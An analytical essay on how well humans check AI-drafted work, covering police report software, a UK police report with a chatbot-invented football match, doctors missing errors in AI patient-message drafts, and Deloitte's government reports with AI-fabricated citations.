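Utah's best-known incident since its law took effect was harmless. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) reports that a body camera in Heber City picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and an AI program wrote that the officer had turned into a frog. A sergeant told FOX 13 News, in *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, that this was when the department learned the importance of correcting such reports. By then, Utah had required officers to certify their review for about seven months. This error was easy to spot, but a threat from a crime drama playing in the background might have ended up in the report as the suspect's words, and the officer would have had to remember or replay the scene to notice.

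Prosecutors can also act without a new law, because police need prosecutors to accept their reports. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police it would not accept any narrative produced with AI assistance. In Arizona, the Maricopa County Attorney's Office has emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in their narratives, according to *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026).

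### Does the software save time?

Departments buy these tools mainly to save time, and a proper check uses up some of the time saved. *No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of Draft One. The preregistered trial compared how long 85 patrol officers in a medium-sized police department took to write 755 reports. Officers with the software were not significantly faster. The trial covered one department and an early version of the software, so the result may not hold for the current product.

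Police departments' own figures looked much better. KQED reports that in Fort Collins, Colorado, reports took an average of 8 minutes with Draft One and 23 minutes without it. But this was not a randomised comparison, and officers may have used the software for simpler incidents. They almost certainly did if Fort Collins kept Axon's default limits, which exclude felonies and arrests. Officers' impressions are also unreliable. In a survey after a randomised trial at one department, 48% of the officers who had used the AI tool said it saved them time, yet they did not rate its effect on speed significantly higher than officers who had not used it did.

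Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. According to EFF, their deputy chief said the time officers spent reviewing the drafts cut into the time saved by generating them. This is to be expected if officers review the drafts properly. Even the 15 minutes that Fort Collins reported saving would disappear if an officer replayed a 15-minute recording. A department that counts on large savings has a reason not to check closely how its officers review drafts.

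In a later experiment on report quality, 92 sergeants and more senior officers judged 80 reports from a randomised trial without knowing which ones involved AI. Across 354 evaluations, they rated the AI-assisted reports about the same overall but lower on accuracy (*p* = 0.038, so a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if there were no real difference). They also scored the AI-assisted reports lower on all six aspects of quality. These scores are not independent, since a reviewer who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several counts. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than six coin tosses all landing the same way, which has a chance of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%.

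The ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes AI-written police reports, takes the results as a sign that experienced managers can spot problems in a report even when it is well written. That may be true, but the managers approved the AI reports just as often as the others. If supervisors notice that a report seems less accurate and still approve it, their approval adds little protection. The managers also judged accuracy from the text alone, without comparing the reports with the recordings.

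### West Midlands Police and a match that never happened

In Britain, West Midlands Police sent Birmingham's safety advisory group a report that included a football match invented by a chatbot. The group was deciding whether fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv could attend a match against Aston Villa in the city on 6 November 2025. The report rated the match as high risk and referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham, which had never taken place. Police could not have checked that claim against body camera footage. The group barred Maccabi's fans, citing the police's advice.

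West Ham and Maccabi had never played each other. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told a parliamentary committee that West Ham had beaten the Greek club Olympiacos 1–0 on the date in question, 9 November 2023, according to The Jewish Chronicle. He would have expected an intelligence officer to ask London's Metropolitan Police how the Maccabi fans had behaved. A phone call to the force or a check of West Ham's results would have been enough to reveal the error.

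Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told MPs in early January that the error came from a Google search and denied that his force had used AI. On 14 January he wrote to correct this. The error had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI chatbot, as Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports. More than two months after the match, he still did not know how a key document came to contain a false claim. A record of who had used which program, like the one California requires, would have shown him where the claim came from.

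The home secretary had asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine the affair. Its *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* drew on about 200 documents and interviews with the Dutch commanders who had policed a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024. The inspectors found eight inaccuracies, including the invented match. The force had also overstated how many Dutch officers were on duty in Amsterdam. In a statement reproduced in Westminster Brief's *West Midlands Police*, the home secretary told the Commons that claims about attacks on taxi drivers and the mass tearing down of Palestinian flags were exaggerated or untrue. The inspectorate called the force's validation of intelligence a "significant concern" and its record keeping "poor".

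The ban cannot be attributed to Copilot alone, because most of the other errors also favoured it. The inspectorate found that the force had overstated the threat from Maccabi's fans and understated the risk to them. The chief inspector also doubted that the force had fully considered the consequences of its preferred option, according to The National (2026). If the force had checked its evidence against outside sources, it would probably have caught the invented match and the other errors. Guildford stepped down, and the force apologised after the Home Affairs Committee published its own critical report, as Hello Rayo's *West Midlands Police respond to Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban report* describes.

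California's law would probably not have covered this document, because it applies to systems that draft reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. The phrase "other law enforcement record" in Utah's law is broad enough to include it. But an officer could have read the report carefully and certified it in good faith, because nothing in it showed that the match was invented.

### Two people for a biometric match

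The EU's AI Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which police can use, for example, to search a database for a face from a security camera. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 requires the system to be able to log when each use began and ended, which database it searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result.

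So the log lists the people who checked, whereas California's trail lists the person who used the AI. The word "separately" also matters, because a second person who merely trusts the first adds little, as happened with the two law firms in *Lacey*. But the Act does not require the log to show what the two checkers compared or how long they took.

The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates. A much larger exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of these systems, so governments could exempt many of the cases where a false match does the most harm. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments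 to its technology laws, moves the date to 2 December 2027.

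## AI-drafted messages to patients: how often doctors miss errors

When a lawyer or a police officer misses an error in an AI draft, it usually comes to light only if someone else looks for it. In medicine, researchers have given doctors drafts with known errors and counted how many the doctors sent. Most of these studies concern replies to messages that patients send through a hospital's website, where the doctor is often the last person to read a reply before the patient does. In the best-known experiment, doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

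### From inbox to reply

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Stanford's clinics tried in the summer of 2023. It ran inside medical record software from Epic, a large supplier to American hospitals. When a patient's message arrived, one language model sorted it into a category such as test results or medications. GPT-4 then wrote a reply from the message, the last clinic note and a few details such as the patient's age and allergies. The clinician saw the draft with the message and could start from it or from a blank reply. GPT-4 did not receive the rest of the chart, so clinicians had to open the chart to check whether a draft conflicted with, say, a scan from two years earlier.

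At UC San Diego, each AI-assisted reply also included a default line telling the patient that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" it. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) includes a draft that already ends with this line. The line was therefore in place before any review had happened, and a doctor could certify the review just by leaving it in.

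The drafts did not save time at either hospital. In San Diego, access to drafts was associated with 21.8% more reading time and 17.9% longer replies, while writing time did not change significantly. Among the doctors who started first, median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds, and they then took about a minute to write. That is long enough to read a draft but leaves little time to look anything up in a chart. Stanford's 162 clinicians used only 20% of the available drafts, though those who answered the surveys felt less burdened.

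These early results come from 2023 software, and later results vary. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study at a non-English-speaking hospital, clinicians started from the draft in 58% of cases. Those who kept more than a tenth of the draft's text kept 86% of it on average. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of drafts.

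Clinicians can screen out errors by ignoring a draft, and they seem to pick the better ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes software that looks for errors in drafts. It counted 0.69 errors per draft, but only 0.27 in the drafts clinicians used. That is still about one error for every four drafts used, although the software's count is not the same as a doctor's.

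### Twenty doctors and four bad drafts

Biro and colleagues ran the experiment that tested this check directly, and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each doctor received 18 patient messages with AI drafts and edited the drafts until they were ready to send. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

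- a misspelled drug name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

A doctor could catch the first two errors by looking up the drug and the current guidance. The other two were harder to catch because every sentence in the draft could be true in general. Checking each claim against a source would not reveal them, so the doctor had to notice that the patient's message described an emergency.

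In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed the errors in 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 missed each of the four errors, and only one doctor corrected them all. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft without changing a word, so at least four doctors per draft must have edited the text but left the error in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that someone checked the draft. The minimum-edit setting in Axon's police software has the same weakness.

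Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the tool, 95% found it helpful and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Only 70% called the drafts accurate, so some doctors apparently trusted the tool despite doubting its accuracy.

The percentages are rough because only 20 doctors took part. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 41% to 85%. Four errors are also too few to show which kinds doctors catch best. Because every doctor worked from drafts, the experiment can't show that the drafts caused the misses. Some of these doctors might have overlooked the child's symptoms when writing from scratch.

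Doctors may catch more or fewer errors in real practice than in the experiment. A doctor who knows the patient may notice things a stranger would not, and will probably take more care when a real person could be harmed. But 4 of the experiment's 18 drafts (22%) were wrong, and if errors are rarer in practice, doctors may be less alert to them. The experiment does show that practising doctors can read a dangerous draft, knowing that their job is to correct it, and send it anyway. A hospital that relies on their review should measure how well it works.

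### Newer models and visit notes

Nobody appears to have repeated Biro's experiment with a current model, but there is more recent evidence on the drafts themselves. In July 2026, researchers at Dartmouth presented a study of 146,000 messages between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. They compared drafts from Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three smaller models with clinicians' actual replies, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. The drafts often contained errors or failed to ask a relevant follow-up question. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that unnecessary detail also led to extra editing, and that correcting a draft could take longer than writing a reply from scratch.

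*Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) reports more encouraging results. For 51 messages, clinicians preferred drafts from two hospital-run systems to Epic's and expected to edit them less. The biggest improvements were in completeness and empathy, and the differences in correctness were smaller. The sample was small and selected, but the pattern is a little worrying because a warmer, fuller reply may seem more trustworthy without being much more accurate.

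Doctors also use AI "scribes", which listen to an appointment and draft the note for the patient's record. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of three commercial scribes on the same 142 simulated consultations. Of 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one verified failure, most often missing or wrong information about allergies and medicines. Two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations.

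Fox and colleagues cite another study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Either the software raised many false alarms or the clinicians missed most of the errors, and the two figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

Some mistakes are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an AI scribe that turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care. But after a patient described a history of cancer, a draft from the same clinic included the advice "continue chemotherapy". A cardiologist should not give that advice, but it would look normal in a cancer patient's record. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* warns of a similar problem when software confuses the speakers and records a doctor's question as something the patient reported.

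In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians considered their scribe safe as long as someone reviewed each note before submitting it. They based this view on an audit of a random sample of their own notes, which would leave out any errors they didn't notice.

### Why doctors miss errors

Automation bias is the best-documented explanation for why doctors miss errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller for very experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

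The researchers set the error rate far higher than it would be in clinical use, so these figures don't predict how radiologists perform at work. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice misled doctors to a similar extent when they thought it came from a human expert. That finding matters for second reviews like Sullivan & Cromwell's, where the reviewer receives a colleague's finished text.

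People can also trust a system too much when it raises no alarm. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many errors, but it suggests that readers search less carefully where the software has marked nothing.

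Anchoring is a related problem, in which a first suggestion pulls later judgements towards it. A doctor writing her own reply has to decide what is wrong and how urgent it is, but with a fluent draft she can accept its answer and adjust the wording. *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, *Lancet Digital Health*, 2024) studied this with six cancer doctors, who first answered simulated patient messages themselves, then edited GPT-4's replies until they would be willing to send them.

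The edited replies resembled GPT-4's drafts much more than the doctors' own replies. On average, the doctors' own replies were 34 words long, GPT-4's drafts were 169, and the edited versions were 160. GPT-4's drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the doctors' own replies, but less often included instructions to come in for an examination. Agreement between doctors, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.10 to 0.52.

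More agreement could be an improvement, since patients with the same symptoms should get the same advice whoever answers, but doctors who all follow the same draft will also share its mistakes. In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), the doctors judged that GPT-4's draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the situation was. Doctors should judge urgency independently, but it is the judgement that anchoring is most likely to distort.

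The third explanation is that people stop looking for errors they rarely find. Medical Economics quotes Biro and colleagues as saying that the large share of good drafts in their experiment "may have resulted in vigilance decrement". This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it because they did not vary the share of bad drafts.

A hospital survey in Romania gives indirect support. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) covered 126 health professionals, of whom 56 used AI for clinical documents at least weekly. Although 64% of these users had already come across an error that could have affected a patient, they said they checked only 70% of the output line by line, and people probably overstate how much they check. Those who trusted AI more tended to check less, though the correlation was modest (−0.31).

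### When better drafts are harder to check

If people check less as errors become rarer, a more accurate AI makes each remaining error more likely to get through. How much this matters depends on how well doctors checked to begin with. If a share *e* of drafts contain an error and doctors catch a share *c* of those errors, then *e* × (1 − *c*) of all drafts reach patients with an error.

Suppose that 5% of drafts are wrong and doctors catch a third of the errors, as in Biro's experiment. Then the AI improves and only 0.5% of drafts are wrong, but doctors check less carefully and catch only 10% of the errors. The table compares this with a much stricter check that also becomes less effective. All the figures are hypothetical and assume one error per faulty draft.

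| Scenario | Wrong drafts per 10,000 | Share caught | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak check, older AI | 500 | 33% | 333 |
| Weak check, AI ten times better | 50 | 10% | 45 |
| Strict check, older AI | 500 | 95% | 25 |
| Strict check, AI ten times better | 50 | 40% | 30 |

With the weak check, patients are much safer after the improvement, even though doctors have become careless. Even if doctors stopped checking altogether, 50 errors would get through, compared with 333 before. A tenfold improvement can let more errors through only if the original check caught more than 90% of them, as the strict one did.

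The dilemma makes the human check harder to defend as the main safeguard, but it doesn't justify keeping a worse AI, at least where doctors catch as few errors as they did in Biro's experiment. Under the weak check, doctors originally read 60 drafts for each error they caught, and with the better AI they would read 2,000. It would be hard to keep anyone attentive at that rate, and a doctor might reasonably conclude that the check was a waste of time.

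The outcome could be worse than this arithmetic implies for two reasons. First, the errors clinicians miss may be the subtle ones. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* raises this possibility for research papers, where better AI may produce fewer obvious mistakes but more that readers fail to recognise. Second, clinicians may use more drafts as the drafts improve. If they went from using a fifth of drafts to using all of them, five times as many errors would reach patients at the same error and catch rates.

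Nobody seems to have measured how the share of errors doctors catch changes as errors become rarer. A hospital could estimate that share for its own doctors by planting errors in drafts or by having someone recheck a sample of sent messages.

### What California's AB 3030 rewards

California's AB 3030 took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the law firm BCLP. When a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to a patient about clinical matters, the message must include a notice saying so and instructions for reaching a human. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills (Morgan Lewis, 2024).

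A message does not need the notice if it has been "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider" (California Legislature, 2024). Legislators added this exemption by amendment, according to the Medical Board of California (2024), which can discipline doctors for violations.

The exemption gives clinics a good reason to have a clinician read every message, because most would presumably rather not tell patients that AI wrote it. But it requires only that the clinician read the message, not that they catch its errors. The doctors in Biro's experiment who sent the draft about a stomach virus would probably have qualified, as long as they had read it. LexBlog warns that clinicians' review could become a rubber stamp and that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security.

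The patient also loses the warning that an AI drafted the reply, which might have led her to question advice that doesn't fit her symptoms. She is the last person who can catch the error. The benefit of a warning is probably small, since patients would soon ignore a notice that appeared on every message. UC San Diego's default line told patients about the AI even though a doctor was supposed to review each reply, so hospitals can choose not to use the exemption.

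A better exemption would require evidence of the review. California already requires police to keep the AI's first draft of a report, and clinics could do the same with messages. Clinics may already have much of the other evidence in their computer logs. The San Diego and Stanford researchers took their timings from logs that record when a clinician opens a message, starts a reply and sends it. Similar logs could show whether anyone opened the patient's chart in between.

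### Training, highlighting and links to the chart

Defenders of human review can fairly reply that most of these doctors had little help. But there is little evidence that training, the obvious remedy, would solve the problem. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received normal AI suggestions, while others received suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases. The doctors who saw the errors reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have reduced the effect of the errors, but it did not eliminate it.

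Software can also point reviewers to likely errors. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested a system for medical summaries that highlights important sentences in the patient's record that the summary seems to omit, and sentences in the summary that the record does not support. Three clinicians completed 75 reviews, some with the highlights and some without, and took about 11 minutes per review either way.

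| Share of real omissions | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Marked by the clinician or the software | 50.4% | 79.0% |

The larger gain, to 79.0%, includes omissions that the software highlighted, even if the clinician ignored them. The clinicians' own performance improved by about ten percentage points, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). They were no more likely to edit an unsupported sentence when the software had flagged it. The software therefore pointed out more errors to the reviewers, but the trial does not show that fewer errors remained in the final text.

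Without highlights, these clinicians found only half of the omissions, even though they knew to look for them and spent 11 minutes on each document. A doctor answering a portal message in a minute and a half will probably do worse, though a message is much shorter. For long hospital records, the software had to highlight 62% to 66% of the source text to meet its safety target, which hardly narrows the search.

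Linking each sentence of a draft to its source makes the draft quicker to check. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, clinicians reported that such links made checking easier, but the study measured usability, not how many errors they caught. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a small pilot in which doctors with linked summaries often reviewed charts faster and just as accurately.

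Links are less useful when the draft leaves something out, because there is no sentence to click on. The reply about a stomach virus, for example, lacked a necessary warning to seek emergency care. Sánchez suggests that clinicians form their own view before they consult the AI. For patient messages, the software could hide the draft until the doctor has chosen how urgently the patient needs care. This would take a few seconds and keep the draft from influencing the judgement that GPT-4 most often got wrong in Chen's study, but nobody appears to have tested it.

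## Deloitte's reports to governments: who checks a consultant's sources

Hospitals expect a clinician to read each AI draft before it goes to the patient. But when a government buys a report from a consulting firm, each can assume the other has checked the sources. In 2025 journalists exposed false references in reports that Deloitte, one of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms, had sold to governments in Australia and Canada.

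### A book that does not exist

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that penalise people on income support who don't meet its conditions. The software had wrongly affected at least 1,326 people, and the department wanted to know whether the software followed the law. CFO Dive puts the contract's original value at about A$440,000. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025, and the department released it on 14 August, according to the department's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025).

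Eight days later the Australian Financial Review sent the department a list of suspicious references, according to correspondence released by DEWR (2025). The newspaper had heard from a welfare academic, apparently Chris Rudge of Sydney University, who said he had alerted the media (Fortune, 2025). In six footnotes, Deloitte had cited *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*, a book it attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. Crawford confirmed that neither this book nor another one attributed to her existed. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also seemed to be invented, and one by Terry Carney was cited under the wrong title.

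On 27 August the newspaper asked about a worse error. Deloitte had quoted the judge in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a 2019 case about the automated debt scheme Robodebt, as ruling that welfare entitlements "cannot lawfully be reduced based on an assumption unsupported by evidence". Deloitte attributed the quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of her orders, but her orders have no such paragraphs. It also misspelled her name and gave the case a citation that belongs to an unrelated migration dispute.

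### What the department checked

Department staff had looked at the footnotes before accepting the report. Emails released by DEWR (2025) show that an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve "formatting issues" three days before delivery. Nine were broken links, so somebody had clicked through the references. But the broken links seem to have belonged to real sources. The invented books and article had no web address, so testing links could not show that they were fake.

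The department also had an earlier chance to catch the error, because Crawford's non-existent book appears in the second footnote of Deloitte's companion report from June, *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025).

After the newspaper's questions, department staff checked the citations one by one and logged the results. They flagged about a third of the final report's roughly 140 entries. Many had small errors, such as a wrong date, but staff could not find the source for about twenty. If staff had done the same check in early July, they would have stopped the report.

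The log also has weaknesses. Staff noticed in three entries that Deloitte had given an ombudsman's report the wrong number, but passed the same mistake in two others. They accepted as accurate citations that placed one of Carney's articles in two different journals. For a textbook cited at pages 259–263, they recorded only a link to the publisher's page for the book. The log has no column for whether a source supports the sentence it is attached to, or for who checked each entry or when.

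### AI at the last stage

Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, released by the Department of Finance (2025), which manages the government's consulting contracts. After finishing the review, Deloitte's staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool to prepare it for publication. They asked for a shorter summary of *Amato* and told the tools to "complete" and format their source list and draft citations. Completing a citation is riskier than formatting it, because a model may invent a missing title or page number.

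Deloitte had trained its staff to check AI output against the sources, and wrote that their review had caught some errors but not all. Its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, was less defensive in her apology of 14 October, which is in the Senate's records, and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

The first corrections were not very convincing. On 22 August Deloitte drafted a media statement saying that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". It replaced all six references to Crawford's non-existent book with a chapter she had co-written. But the original footnotes cited pages between 45 and 125, while the chapter begins on page 232, according to the corrected version of Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025), dated 26 September. Deloitte appears to have looked for a real work to support sentences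 it had already written. It replaced the invented Adams article with one about the information commissioner's office, introduced with "Cf", which signals a comparison rather than direct support.

Deloitte did not at first tell the employment department that AI had caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary, complained about this on 8 September after seeing the letter to Finance. Her department had agreed to AI for analysing computer code, but not for footnotes. When Deloitte listed its changes to the corrected report, it mentioned adding a disclosure of AI use for the code analysis but not for the faulty footnotes.

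Rishniw also asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, because the payment depended on a report of professional quality. Deloitte repaid the money, which was about 22% of the contract's value. According to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), the partner responsible was leaving the firm by December, and officials told senators they could seek more money if Deloitte had breached the government's code of conduct for suppliers.

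### Did the findings survive?

Deloitte has insisted from the first day that the errors did not affect its findings. On the evening of 22 August, hours after the first questions arrived, it assured the department that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". Five days later, the newspaper raised the invented quotation, which was in the main text. Deloitte had not finished checking the report when it gave that assurance, so it could not have known that the rest was sound.

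Deloitte's report was still mostly right about its main finding, that the department could not trace its software's rules back to the law. Reviewers had tested 368 rules and found that only 83 (23%) had a clear legal or policy basis and worked as specified. The evidence came from the department's documents, its code and interviews with staff, so removing the academic footnotes would not change the count. Rudge himself hesitated to call the whole report illegitimate, because other evidence agreed with it, according to The Guardian's *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report* (2025). But the finding needs its own check, because AI had helped to analyse the code and Deloitte acknowledged that matching rules to laws was partly subjective.

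Deloitte's corrected report still cites *Amato*, but for a narrower point. It quotes the real paragraph 9, in which the judge calls the conclusion that Amato owed a debt "irrational, in the requisite legal sense". This supports the claim that the government could not establish her debt from averaged tax data alone. The invented quotation stated a general rule about welfare entitlements, whereas the real orders, which both sides had agreed to, concerned only Amato's debt.

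In a recommendation on how to manage the software, Deloitte cited Carney's article in favour of building the system from separate modules. The academic who contacted the newspaper objected that Carney argues against excessively restrictive conditions on welfare. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and replied that a modular system could treat people more individually. That may be true, but it is Deloitte's argument, not Carney's, so readers who trusted the recommendation because a welfare law expert seemed to endorse it now have less reason to trust it.

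The effect of a false reference depends on what evidence remains without it. False references are also evidence of how carefully the firm worked. Readers cannot inspect Deloitte's interviews, so they have to trust that it reported them carefully, which is harder when it has cited books that don't exist. Rishniw warned that the citation errors risked undermining the "substance and credibility" of the analysis.

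The correction process gives some reason for doubt. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed what the firm called a comprehensive independent review, but the September version dates the proceedings of a 2021 conference to 2001. It also cites DEWR's own statistics for a claim by the Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare group, and puts the council's paper in the next footnote. On the report's web page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), DEWR described the September changes as "a small number of corrections". It replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 without explaining on that page what had been wrong.

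### No court and no opponent

A lawyer who signs a brief owes a duty to the court, and opposing lawyers are paid to attack the brief. In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers reported within two weeks that they could not find the cited cases. A consultant mainly answers to the client, who may have little reason to look for faults in the references. DEWR's officials had good reason to examine what Deloitte's report said about their software, but much less reason to look up a law book it cited. Birmingham's safety group was in a similar position when it relied on a police report that included an invented football match.

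Even the corrected report contains a disclaimer that Deloitte had "not attempted to verify these sources independently", referring to academic literature and other outside material. Deloitte probably meant it had not retested other people's research, which would be reasonable. But a client who reads the disclaimer literally should ask who confirmed that the sources exist.

Outside scrutiny is less reliable than the eight days between publication and discovery suggest. The report was public and its subject controversial, so an expert in welfare law happened to read it closely, but by then seven weeks had passed since Deloitte delivered it. The Finance Department, too, learned of the errors from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*. An expert may never closely read a report on a duller subject, or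 one that a government keeps confidential.

### Newfoundland and Labrador

In Canada, too, journalists found the errors. On 22 November 2025 The Independent, a local news outlet, reported fake citations in Deloitte's health workforce report for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The report cost nearly C$1.6 million. Tech Newsday reported in *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm's AI citation errors* that an emeritus professor listed as co-author of one cited article said it was entirely fabricated. Deloitte later admitted that the false citations came from AI.

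The premier ordered a review of the province's guidelines, and the procurement agency changed its contract templates ten days after the story. The provincial accountants' body also opened an investigation into Deloitte, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*.

The province also had a problem that a check by the consultant would not have solved. In September 2025, CBC/Radio-Canada had reported AI-generated errors in the province's ten-year education plan. The people who wrote the plan believed the errors had been added within government after they handed in their draft, and the education department later seemed to agree in a statement. A client that edits a report has to check the edited version, even if the supplier's draft had no errors.

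### What the new contracts require

Australia already had optional model AI clauses for government contracts by 1 July 2025. They required suppliers to get the buyer's approval to use AI and to check its output (Johnson Winter Slattery, 2025). The law firm Mallesons notes that even a consultant's background research with AI would need consent under the clauses, and warns that constant approvals could delay a large project.

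The Department of Finance has since added AI terms to its standard documents for hiring consultants. The client now chooses whether to allow AI. If it does, the supplier may use only approved systems, must check their output and must keep detailed records of their use. Under these terms, Deloitte's unapproved use of AI on the footnotes would have been a clear breach. The department that hired Deloitte would have had a stronger claim to its money, but the terms would not have revealed the breach.

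The duties to check and keep records apply only if the client has allowed AI. A supplier who secretly uses it despite a ban breaks the contract, but has no specific duty under these clauses to verify the text. Another planned clause is better because it doesn't depend on disclosure. According to the Oberon Review, it would make consultants fully responsible for their work "regardless of whether generative AI is used".

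In Newfoundland and Labrador, suppliers must declare every intended or potential use of AI before they win a contract, and the government may audit that use. Canada's federal procurement department also requires suppliers to identify AI use in advance, Medicine Hat News (2025) reports. As with disclosure to a court, someone still has to check the sources after a supplier discloses its use of AI.

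The published descriptions of these terms don't mention a check by the client before it accepts a report. Such a check could be fairly quick if the contract required the supplier to hand over a copy of every cited source and the client opened a random sample before making the final payment. If 20 of a report's 140 references are untraceable, as in DEWR's log, a sample of ten has about an 80% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of twenty about 96%. A sample won't find every bad reference, but one invented book is enough reason to send the whole report back and withhold payment until the supplier has checked everything. DEWR had already paid the last instalment and had to ask for it back.

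There is little evidence from 2026 on whether the new terms work. *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), a Department of Finance briefing for Senate hearings that February, notes that three official reports on consultancy contracts recorded no breaches of the supplier code. But those reports cover only contracts worth at least A$2 million, so they would not have included Deloitte's. A proposed register of seriously underperforming suppliers would cover digital contracts that are worth more than A$4 million or strategically important, so it could also miss a report of this size.

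Finance can impose a stronger penalty than a partial refund. In August 2024 it suspended another supplier, McNair yellowSquares, from the same panel of approved consultants over an employee's misconduct. It lifted the suspension a year later, after the firm had improved its training and data validation and introduced spot checks by supervisors. In December 2025 officials told senators that they were also reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). Losing that place would cost a firm that sells many reports to the government far more than the A$97,587 refund.

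## What software can check and what it leaves to people

After a newspaper raised concerns, the Australian department that had hired Deloitte checked about 140 references by hand. Software could have done part of that work before Deloitte delivered the report, because looking up a title or case number is simple and repetitive. Recent tests suggest that software is very good at such look-ups. It is much worse at judging whether a real source supports the sentence that cites it, and it raises many false alarms.

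### How often ChatGPT gets a citation wrong

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues at Princeton published a study of how often ChatGPT gets legal citations wrong. They took real filings that contained fake cases and worked out prompts that could have produced them. They gave 92 of these prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT's free default model, then looked up the more than 8,000 resulting citations in CourtListener and Westlaw.

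The early GPT-3.5 models got about 25% of citations wrong. The error rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, and chance is unlikely to explain the rise (*p* = 0.001). Newer models also put more citations in each document, so a brief can contain more false ones even at the same error rate.

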